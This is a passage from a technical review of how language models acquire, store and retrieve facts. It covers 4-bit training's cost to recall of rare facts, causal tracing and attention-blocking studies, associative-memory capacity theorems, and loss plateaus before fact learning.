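where x₄(r) and x₁₆(r) are the points at which the 4-bit and 16-bit models reach that level. They average the gap over recall levels from 20 to 80 percent, and the multiplier is 2 raised to that average. If the 16-bit model recalls half the facts after 10 exposures and the 4-bit model needs 13.2, the multiplier at that level is 1.32.

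Two properties make this a sensible measure, and Lu and Zhang prove both in their first proposition. If low precision delays learning by the same factor everywhere, the multiplier equals that factor. And if one replaces the recall score by any strictly increasing function of it, and changes the levels to match, the multiplier stays the same. A scoring rule that merely stretches or compresses the curve therefore cannot create the gap. (Both hold exactly for continuous curves and only approximately for nine measured points.)

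The main results come from six pairs of runs for each kind of text. The brackets give 95 percent intervals.

| | Synthetic text | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in validation loss with 4 bits | about 0.5% | about 2% |
| Multiplier at equal training tokens | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) |
| Same, with both models tested in 16 bits | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 1.30 (1.13–1.50) |
| Multiplier at equal validation loss | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |
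| Same, with both models tested in 16 bits | 1.21 (1.10–1.34) | 1.11 (0.97–1.26) |

The 4-bit model normally also rounds its numbers during the test, so some of its failures come from that rounding rather than from a lack of knowledge. Testing both models in 16 bits removes this source of error. This reduces the multiplier but leaves most of the gap on synthetic text and well over half of it on web text.

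The rows at equal loss compare the finished 4-bit model with an earlier point in the 16-bit run that had the same validation loss. This is the hardest test of the claim that loss does not capture all differences in factual recall. The claim holds fairly well on synthetic text, although one alternative score, the probability of the whole correct value, gives an interval that just includes 1 (0.99–1.43). On web text, the claim is unsettled. At the matching point, the 16-bit model had seen 5 to 6 percent fewer tokens and was still in the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls to zero, which probably makes the multiplier too low. But when both models are tested in 16 bits, the interval includes 1.

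The multiplier was higher for coarser formats. It was 1.11 for an 8-bit format, barely distinguishable from 1, and 1.61 for MXFP4, a coarser 4-bit format with larger blocks.

### Which facts fall behind

Lu and Zhang also split the final value-token loss by exposure count. On synthetic text, 4-bit training raised this loss by 0.67 to 0.85 nats for facts with one to four exposures and by at most 0.07 nats for facts with 32 or more. The average rise was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 nats when facts were weighted by how often the text states them, as in the validation loss.

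The 4-bit model's recall deficit first appeared about a fifth of the way through training, among the facts with the most exposures, because the models were learning those facts then. Both models soon recalled them, and the deficit shifted to rarer facts. At the end of training, it was largest for facts with two to four exposures, where the 4-bit model's recall was 11 to 12 percentage points lower than the other model's.

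Their third proposition puts this into a formula. Let L(x) be the value-token loss of the 16-bit model on facts with log-exposure x, and suppose that low precision delays learning by a constant δ on that scale. The rise in the average value-token loss is then

ΔL = Σ q(x) 2ˣ [L(x − δ) − L(x)] / Σ q(x) 2ˣ

The terms are as follows:

- q(x) is the share of facts at log-exposure x, which is 1/9 for each group here.
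- 2ˣ is the number of exposures, so q(x) 2ˣ is proportional to the amount of text that states those facts.
- δ is the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier, or 0.40 for a multiplier of 1.32.
- L(x − δ) − L(x) is the cost of the delay. With a multiplier of 1.32, a fact with eight exposures in 4-bit training has the loss that a fact with about six would have in 16-bit training.

By the mean value theorem, each difference in brackets equals δ times the downward slope of the learning curve at some point between x − δ and x. The rise in the average loss is therefore δ times a weighted average of these slopes. Most of the weight falls on frequent facts, which the models have already learned and for which the curve is flat. Rare facts get almost no weight, although they are on the steep part of the curve, where a delay raises the loss most.

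The proposition assumes a constant delay, which is only roughly true. On synthetic text, the multiplier was 1.38 at 30 percent recall and 1.26 at 70 percent. The proposition also assumes that the validation text contains the facts in the same proportions as the training text. In the web-text runs, the validation pages contain none of the invented people, so facts about them have no weight in the loss. Most rare facts have almost no weight in the loss on ordinary validation sets.

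### How rounding errors cost exposures

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. Lu and Zhang used 4-bit arithmetic in one pass at a time. The model needed 1.18 times as many exposures with a 4-bit forward pass and 1.13 times as many with a 4-bit backward pass. The product of these factors is close to the 1.32 measured when both passes were 4-bit. The 4-bit backward pass raised the validation loss by only 0.1 percent, even though the model needed 13 percent more exposures.

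They then ran the backward pass in 16 bits and added random noise that averaged zero and had the same size and block pattern as the rounding error. The noise slowed the learning of facts by a factor of 1.11, close to the effect of the rounding itself. Errors that cancel out on average are therefore enough to slow this learning.

In their explanation, each exposure to a fact changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on its value tokens. This progress adds up, and recall begins once the total exceeds a threshold τ. Adam sets the size of each change. It keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by √v, so weights with large, erratic gradients get smaller steps.

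If g is the gradient that one exposure contributes for a given weight, and η is the learning rate, that weight moves by −ηg/√v. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the fact by ηg²/√v. Rounding errors with mean square s² raise Adam's average from v to v + s², which shortens every step. The fact then needs more exposures by the factor

m = Σ (g²/√v) / Σ (g²/√(v + s²))

where both sums run over all the weights. The threshold τ cancels, so the delay does not depend on how much progress a fact needs. If the rounding error were as large as the ordinary gradient at every weight, with s² = v, the factor would be √2, or about 1.41.

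A noisier gradient shortens Adam's steps in the direction of the signal, and it also makes noise a larger part of each update, because Adam keeps the overall size of its updates roughly constant. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about √(1 + s²/v). A higher learning rate could lengthen the steps again, but it would amplify the noise as much as the signal.

To separate the two effects, Lu and Zhang used the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. The average of the gradient sets the direction of the step, and the average of its square sets the divisor. They computed each gradient both without noise and with noise twice the size of the NVFP4 error, then used the noisy version in one average or in both.

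- **Noise in the divisor only** shortens the steps but keeps them clean. It cost a factor of 1.10. The result closely matched 16-bit training at a learning rate lowered by 1.356, a figure they had calculated from the formula beforehand. The cost of such a lower rate shrank as training went on.
- **Noise in both averages** cost a factor of 1.33, which is 1.21 times the cost of noise in the divisor alone (1.05–1.39). The additional cost did not shrink, even in the final phase of training. It made up about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, though the interval runs from 38 to 91 percent.
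- **Noise in the direction only** made training unstable, and six of eight runs diverged.

A further test confirmed that shorter steps do not fully explain NVFP4's disadvantage. If they did, raising the learning rate to compensate should have removed the disadvantage, reducing the NVFP4 multiplier to 0.76 times its previous value. The multiplier was instead 0.99 times its previous value (0.87–1.13).

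One prediction failed at twice the usual learning rate. Noise in the divisor should again have had the same effect as a correspondingly lower rate, but it required 1.66 times as many exposures. The equivalence seems to hold only near the learning rate Lu and Zhang normally used. The argument also covers only errors that average to zero. Rounding in the forward pass biases the gradient, so the two-thirds share may not apply to full 4-bit training.

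### Predicting the cost from gradients

Calculating m does not require a recall test. Lu and Zhang measured g, v and s² on finished 16-bit models and calculated the multiplier for 17 combinations of number format, partial rounding and added noise, without fitting anything to the measured multipliers. The predicted and measured multipliers had a rank correlation of 0.96.

The formula's predicted values were less accurate than its ranking of the formats. It gives 1.20 for NVFP4, against a measured 1.32, and 1.06 for rounding in the backward pass alone, against a measured 1.13. Some error is expected because the formula accounts only for the shorter steps. It probably ranks the formats well because both effects grow with the same ratio, s²/v. The derivation requires the error to average to zero, and in the seven cases where it does, the correlation was 0.89. The formula could be useful for choosing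 between formats before an expensive run, but the high correlation does not show what causes the full 4-bit deficit.

The result might also be different with another optimizer. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. They compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the different directions in a weight matrix. Both did well on the frequent people, but Muon did much better on the rare ones. The number of exposures needed to learn a rare fact therefore depends partly on the optimizer. The study did not vary numerical precision, and Lu and Zhang tested only AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it is unknown how much 4-bit training would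 impair the learning of rare facts under Muon.

### Remedies that help the loss more than recall

Developers may tune 4-bit training until the loss looks right and assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model has also learned the facts. Lu and Zhang tested five remedies on synthetic text. For each remedy, the table gives the share of the loss gap closed and the share of the extra exposures needed to learn a fact that were eliminated, on a logarithmic scale.

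| Remedy | Loss gap closed | Exposure cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's published recipe, adapted to small models | 60% | 42% |
| The same recipe with an 8-bit backward pass | 58% | 46% |
| 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training | 46% | 35% |
| A simplified recipe | 42% | 34% |
| 8-bit backward pass | 39% | 25% |

In every row, the share of the loss gap closed is higher than the share of the exposure cost removed, but the difference is statistically clear only for the adapted recipe and for switching to 16 bits near the end. On web text, the adapted recipe closed 41 percent of the loss gap and removed an estimated 12 percent of the exposure cost. With three runs, the interval for the 12 percent estimate extends from a substantial worsening to a 45 percent improvement.

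After the late switch from 4-bit to 16-bit training, rare facts that had appeared only before the switch kept their full deficit. Rare facts that appeared only after it still had about half the deficit (36 to 70 percent), which noise at the moment of exposure cannot explain. Lu and Zhang suggest that 4-bit training may delay the formation of circuits that all facts share, but they did not test this.

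They also suggest showing the model knowledge-rich text about m times as often to make up for the delay. They did not test how this would affect the model's other abilities.

### How far the results reach

These results all come from small models. The largest has 97 million weights, and no run exceeds a billion tokens. At that size the multiplier was 1.30 at equal tokens, which gives no sign that the penalty disappears with scale, but commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger and train on far more text. Lu and Zhang also emulated the 4-bit formats by rounding the numbers before multiplying them at full precision, so they did not check their results on actual 4-bit hardware. Every run used the same training data order, so the intervals do not include variation from data order.

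The threshold model is simpler than real learning. It assumes that progress toward learning a fact is never undone, whereas Chang and colleagues found that language models partly forget a fact between exposures. It also ignores interactions between facts. These simplifications affect the explanation more than the measurements, because the recall curves and the losses by group do not depend on the threshold model.

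### Splitting the loss

A total can also mislead in the other direction, by making a narrow failure look like a general loss of knowledge. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on synthetic biographies with most weights restricted to three values. They used the summed loss on the names and attributes to calculate how many bits of information about the people each model had stored. At 25 million weights, the restricted model ended up with about 9 percent of the information in its 16-bit counterpart, while its perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. It had stored much more partway through training, then apparently lost most of it.

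Scoring each token position separately showed that the loss had risen only at the month of birth. None of the models had learned to predict the month better than chance, and the restricted models had become far worse than chance. This large loss cancelled out much of the information in the sum, although predictions of the other values had hardly changed. A different learning-rate schedule avoided the collapse and raised the measured total by a factor of 2.7, to about a quarter of the 16-bit figure. A real deficit remained, but it was much smaller than the first total suggested.

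Splitting the loss by exposure count requires knowing the counts, which are hard to obtain for web text. Lu and Zhang recommend planting invented facts in a small part of the training data, with exposure counts chosen in advance, and reporting recall at each count alongside the usual loss. In their web-text runs, the planted biographies made up 7.2 percent of the tokens. Ordinary cross-entropy on the value tokens clearly shows the deficit on rare facts, as long as they are not averaged with frequent ones.

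## How a trained model stores and retrieves a fact

A loss curve can suggest when a model learned a fact, but it doesn't show where the network stores the fact or how the network retrieves it. Researchers have studied storage and retrieval by altering the internals of trained models and checking which answers change. Others have worked out how many facts a network of a given size can store.

### One prompt, step by step

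Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model completes with "Seattle". The name takes up several tokens, and the model has to produce the answer at the last position, after "downtown". In the standard account, this takes four steps:

1. Early attention layers gather the tokens of the name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers at that position recognize the name and add attributes of the Space Needle, including its city.
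3. Attention carries information about the relation, here "is in downtown", to the last position.
4. Later attention heads use the relation to select the city from the vector at the end of the name, and copy it to the last position.

Together, these attention heads and feed-forward layers form the recall circuit. The next section covers how training builds it.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

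Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made the lookup-table view of feed-forward layers precise by treating each neuron as one memory. The layer's output is then

FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is the key of neuron i, vᵢ is its value, and f sets negative numbers to zero. The better x matches a key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds.

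The team tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to passages ending in a particular word, while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

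The team interpreted the values by converting them into next-token probabilities with the model's output layer. In the upper layers, a value's most probable token matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5 percent of the time. This rate is low, but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons, so the prediction combined the outputs of multiple neurons. These results don't support the idea that each fact is stored in a single neuron.

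### Restoring activations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places in a network that matter most to a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

- The clean run records the vector at every position and layer.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the tokens of the name, which usually spoils the answer.
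- The restored run adds the same noise but puts back one clean vector, at one position and layer.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run. If the effect is large, the vector carries much of the information the model needs to answer.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector to its noise-free value, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

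In a further test, they restored a clean vector in a low layer but held the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. The restored vector then lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead made no similar difference. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

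To test this conclusion, they changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, succeeded on 99.8 percent of 10,000 test facts. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded on 99.6 percent, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) made this objection more generally, and found that editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing can also change a fact.

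### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds vectors that matter, but it doesn't show how information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by preventing the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions. They tested GPT-2 and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

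Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 percent. Information about the relation therefore arrives before information about the subject.

The team also examined what the vector at the end of the name contains. They converted it into a ranking of tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When the team zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position, the share fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent. (The conversion is only approximate, especially in early layers.)

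Finally, the model selects one attribute from the many available. For 68.2 percent of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. The same was true of feed-forward layers for 31.3 percent of prompts. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the end of the name, so the attention heads did more than copy that vector's top token.

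Attention heads also seem to store some facts. In 30 percent of these attention updates in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's weights directly linked a token of the name to the answer.

There is less direct evidence for the first step, combining the tokens of the name. The last token is the natural place for this to happen, because it is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others.

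### How well the account has held up

In 2023, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They studied a narrow case in which Pythia 2.8B, an open model, had to say which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes played. The team could read the sport from the vector at the end of the name with a simple linear projection, but they could not break the lookup down into readable neurons or meaningful intermediate steps. Several early feed-forward layers contributed to the lookup, and breaking the connections between them damaged recall. The team's best guess was that these layers act as a lookup table with little further structure. This is plausible because nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so there may be no intermediate reasoning to find.

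*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a more positive conclusion about whether people can interpret the stored values. (Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that split a model's activations into features people can interpret.) Both findings can be true, because individual values may be interpretable even when the model combines hundreds of them to retrieve a fact.

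The importance of feed-forward layers also varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence on Qwen is somewhat mixed, because restoring early attention outputs helped recall but holding them at their corrupted values hardly hurt it. The team based their conclusion on a third test, which set the outputs to zero. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original pattern, with feed-forward layers mattering most relative to attention in layers 3 to 10.

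*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) presents the most detailed challenge to the idea that each fact has one location. The researchers tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name needed no further processing. They then searched for a minimal set of layers up to that point that was sufficient to process the name, feeding the skipped layers vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

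On average, processing at the name was complete by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This agrees with earlier work that placed the lookup in the early to middle layers, but most facts needed several layers. For about four fifths of prompts in both models, the search also found an alternative set of layers that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network.

These results support "distributed" better than the other two adjectives in the title. In LLaMA, only a third of the paths skipped any layer, compared with 79 percent in Qwen. The alternative paths appeared only when the researchers intervened on the model, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use them in normal operation. They also offer an explanation for the editing puzzle. If recall needs several steps in sequence, an edit at any necessary step can change the answer, wherever the fact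 is stored.

Evidence still supports the broad account of recall, in which a model assembles a subject's attributes at the end of the subject's name and attention later moves the requested attribute to the answer position. Feed-forward layers store most factual information in several model families, though Qwen appears to be an exception. The evidence no longer supports assigning a fact to one layer or a few neurons.

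### Facts as overlapping sums

Associative memories help explain how many facts can share the same weights. An associative memory is a matrix that turns a key, such as the vector for a name, into a value, such as the vector for a birthplace. The simplest kind adds up one outer product per fact:

W = Σ u eᵀ

Here e is the key and u is the value. The outer product u eᵀ is a grid of numbers, each an entry of u multiplied by an entry of e. To recall a fact, one multiplies W by the key, takes the dot product of the result with every candidate value, and picks the value with the highest score.

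Take vectors of just two numbers, and store two birthplaces. Dante has the key (1, 0) and Florence the value (1, 0), while Kafka has the key (0, 1) and Prague the value (0, 1). The two outer products add up to

W = [1, 0; 0, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Dante's key gives Florence a score of 1 and Prague a score of 0. Kafka's gives the reverse. The keys are at right angles, so the facts do not interfere.

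Now add Marie Curie, with the key (0.6, 0.8), and Warsaw, with the value (−0.6, 0.8). There is no third direction at right angles to the other two, so Curie's key has to overlap with theirs. The matrix becomes

W = [0.64, −0.48; 0.48, 1.64]

and gives these scores:

| Name | Florence | Prague | Warsaw | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.00 | Florence |
| Kafka | −0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 | Prague |
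| Curie | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | Prague (wrong) |

The model still retrieves the correct birthplaces for Dante and Kafka, but only by small margins. For Dante, Florence's lead over Prague has shrunk from 1 to 0.16. For Curie, Prague scores higher than Warsaw because her key overlaps heavily with Kafka's.

Vectors with more entries let the memory store many more facts. Two random vectors of length 1 with d entries typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. Each other stored fact then raises or lowers the correct answer's score by about 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.001. These disturbances partly cancel, so with 10,000 facts they add up to about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. With a million facts, they add up to about 1, as large as the signal. A memory with d² weights can therefore hold far more than d facts, but it begins to fail well before it holds d² facts.

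ROME is consistent with this account because each edit adds one more outer product to a layer's weights, with a correction that limits interference with other names.

### How many facts fit

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved theorems that formalize this reasoning. They assume fixed, random vectors for the tokens and ask how large a model must be to get every fact right. In the table, N is the number of associations, d is the length of the vectors, and m is the number of feed-forward neurons. For the transformers, S is the number of subjects, R is the number of relations, and D is the largest number of possible objects for one relation, so there are SR facts. H is the number of attention heads, and h is the width of each. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to logarithmic factors".

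| Model | Sufficient size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | d² ≳ N | d² |
| Feed-forward memory | md ≳ N | 2md |
| Transformer with one attention layer | Hh ≳ S + R and d ≳ max(R, D) | 4Hhd |
| The same with a feed-forward layer | Hh ≳ S + R and md ≳ SR | 4Hhd + 2md |

The theorem for linear memories assumes that no two keys share a value. The last row also requires at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the same object.

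A feed-forward layer can hold more facts at the same vector length because its nonlinear function can raise the overlap between two keys to a power. For example, squaring an overlap of 0.03 shrinks it to about 0.001, so the facts interfere less with each other. In the transformer, attention first has to find the subject and relation among irrelevant tokens. Either the attention weights or the feed-forward layer can store the facts.

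If each of N facts has one of M equally likely objects, and the token vectors carry no information about the facts, any scheme needs at least N log₂ M bits to record them all. A model with fewer bits cannot reach zero loss. This explains why capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

Experiments agreed with the theorems. Nichani and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers of many shapes on random facts and measured how many facts each could learn with at least 99 percent accuracy. That number grew linearly with the total number of weights. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, models could make up for having fewer feed-forward weights with more attention weights, as long as attention was large enough to find the relevant tokens. This fits the evidence that attention heads in real models store some facts.

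The capacity theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. For the linear memory, one step of gradient descent on a simplified loss produces exactly the sum of outer products. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), Vural, Bietti and colleagues analyzed three gradient steps in a one-layer transformer that has to find a single informative token in a sequence. With short sequences, the model can reach near-optimal capacity with close to the minimum number of examples, but with longer ones it needs more weights, more examples or both. Experiments with longer training showed a similar pattern. Capacity alone therefore does not determine how many exposures a model needs.

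### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured capacity in 2024 by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. In their data, a person's major takes 6.6 bits to specify, a birth date takes 16, and all the attributes together, including pronoun, take about 48. They calculated the stored bits from the loss on names and attributes, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar later did.

GPT-2-style models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, one person's attributes take up about 24 parameters. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored 1 bit per parameter, so a model can fall well short of its capacity because it has not seen the facts often enough.

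Models without feed-forward layers still came close to storing 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so these layers are not essential for storage. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens and measured how much better the trained model could compress them. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Their figure is probably higher than 2 bits because the tasks differ. A model can compress a random sequence without being able to retrieve any particular item in it, whereas a model trained on biographies has to connect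 each value to a name across sentences with different wording.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They gave one-layer transformers up to 40,000 exposures per fact, tuned the training settings extensively, and looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact. As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the vector length the model needed grew only logarithmically. The number of weights outside the embedding table, which holds one vector per token, therefore grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts.

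This doesn't contradict the counting argument. In these experiments, every entity has its own token, so the embedding table grows with the data, and training adjusts the table's vectors to fit the facts. The information in random facts grows in proportion to their number, so with enough facts, much of it must be stored in the table. A large language model has a fixed vocabulary and spells most names with tokens that many names share, which leaves far less room to store facts this way.

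Nobody can directly count the bits stored in models trained on real text, so Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on questions whose answers are hard to work out from other knowledge, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as one would expect if the weights not used for a given token also hold facts.

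Li also found no clear improvement over time among models of the same size. This suggests that, for rare facts, better training methods have not made up for a lack of weights, although the models also differ in their training data. Storing a fact may take far fewer weights than reasoning with it. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a model needs about 124 weights for every bit of knowledge it can reliably reason over.

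## The loss plateau before the first facts are learned

A network with enough capacity to store facts can still train for thousands of steps without learning any of them. In pretraining experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, small transformers quickly learned what kinds of answer exist, then made no visible progress for a long time before they began to connect answers to people. The value-token loss is flat during this plateau, so it doesn't show what is changing inside the network, even though it is computed only on the tokens that state the answers.

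### Three phases

In the standard run, the 44-million-weight network trains for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people. Each step covers 128 biographies, so each person appears about 32 times in the whole run. Zucchet and colleagues add up the loss over all the tokens of a value, which puts the no-knowledge baseline at about 6.8 nats per attribute. Training goes through three phases:

1. **Learning the distribution.** The value-token loss soon falls to the baseline as the network learns which values each attribute can take.
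2. **The plateau.** The loss stays near the baseline, and the network gets almost no values right.
3. **Learning individuals.** The loss drops below the baseline and accuracy climbs as the network learns which values belong to whom.

The same pattern appeared when the team changed the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of people, and in models with up to 400 million weights. It also appeared when they replaced attention with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports similar stages in a different synthetic set-up.

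The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. Across populations from 4,000 to 256,000 people, it grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Everyone was equally common in these runs, so doubling the population halved how often each person appeared. Because the plateau also lasted about twice as long, each person had appeared about the same number of times when it ended. In this set-up, the plateau therefore seems to end at a threshold number of exposures per person.

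### Attention patching

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the network spends the plateau building the attention part of the recall circuit. They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model in the usual way and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Start a new run from the same initial weights.
3. Feed each batch to both the new model and one frozen checkpoint of the reference model. At every layer, the new model uses the checkpoint's attention patterns in place of its own.
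4. Train the rest of the new model on the ordinary loss, leaving the checkpoint unchanged.

The new model receives only the checkpoint's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each earlier one. It gets none of the checkpoint's feed-forward weights, so it still has to learn what each person studied.

The new model generally learned faster with patterns from later checkpoints, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau, when the reference model had learned almost nothing about anyone. The patterns of a model that has already learned the facts could in principle contain information about them, but this probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

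The exceptions were patterns from very early in training, after 500 or 1,000 steps, which were worse than those of an untrained network. The team's measurements of attention suggest why. When an early network is about to predict a value, it attends much less to the person's name than to the words that indicate the type of attribute, and it needs only those words to match the overall distribution of values. Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau.

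Another part of the circuit, which combines the tokens of a name at its last token, appeared within a few hundred steps, so the time it takes to form probably doesn't explain the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues caution that this part may form unusually early in their data, where the full name helps the network predict which sentence template comes next.

### Why errors do not reach the name

The team explains the plateau in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a network should change to correct an error. When the network gives the right major a low probability, the backward pass sends an error signal from that position to earlier computations. The signal would be most useful at the end of the person's name, where feed-forward layers could learn to add the major, but it has to travel through attention to get there.

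When an attention head mixes information from several positions, the gradient passing back through the mix to each position is proportional to that position's attention weight. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, the last token of the name receives one fiftieth of the weight, and most of the rest goes to words unrelated to the person's major. Whatever the feed-forward layers add at the name is also scaled by one fiftieth on its way to the answer. Raising the weight on that token to one half makes the gradient reaching it through the mix 25 times as strong.

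This creates a circular problem. Attention has little reason to favour the name until the network has stored something useful there, and the network stores information slowly until attention favours the name. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how training escapes from it in a toy model. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn both the function and where to look. Early in training, its progress is approximately

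rate of change of w = (1 + a) / (T√d)

rate of change of a = w / (T√d)

Here w measures how much of the function the model has learned, and a measures how far the last vector's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero. At first only w can grow, and it grows slowly because the relevant vector makes up just 1/T of the mix. Once w is above zero, a begins to grow, and each then speeds up the other. The loss hardly changes for a time roughly proportional to T√d times a logarithmic factor, and then drops sharply.

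In this model, the stored function begins to improve slightly before attention does. This is compatible with the claim that the recall circuit in the biography experiments forms before the feed-forward layers store most of the facts, because a small early change in the weights can be enough to guide attention. Two-layer transformers trained with Adam on a more realistic version of the task had the same kind of plateau, but its length scaled differently, roughly as T^0.8 and d^1.29.

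*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports a similar bottleneck in shallow transformers learning algorithmic tasks. Attention improved during the plateau while performance stayed flat, and intervening on attention substantially changed how long the plateau lasted.

During a plateau, small gradients still lower the loss, but the drop is too small to see on a loss curve until the two kinds of progress begin to reinforce each other.

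### Relations before subjects

Nichani and colleagues proved that a simple model learns in a similar order. Each training sequence contains a subject, a relation and irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict the object. The model is a single attention layer without softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and its token vectors are all at right angles to one another. The proof treats training as continuous and following the exact gradient, averaged over all possible examples.

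Under these assumptions, the loss eventually reaches zero. If there are also far more subjects than relations, and enough different irrelevant tokens, the model goes through a stage where it uses only the relation to answer. At this stage, the weights for relations have grown, but those for subjects and irrelevant tokens are still close to zero. The model would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

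Nichani and colleagues ran an example with 16 subjects and four relations, each with its own eight possible answers:

| Stage | Information used | Possible answers | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 32 | log 32 = 3.47 |
| Plateau | Relation | 8 | log 8 = 2.08 |
| End | Relation and subject | 1 | 0 |

The model learns relations first because each relation appears in a quarter of the examples and each subject in only a sixteenth, so the weights for relations receive a stronger signal. Subjects are more informative in this example. A subject on its own narrows the choice to about four answers, one per relation, which would give a loss of log 4, or 1.39 nats, lower than the loss from using the relation alone.

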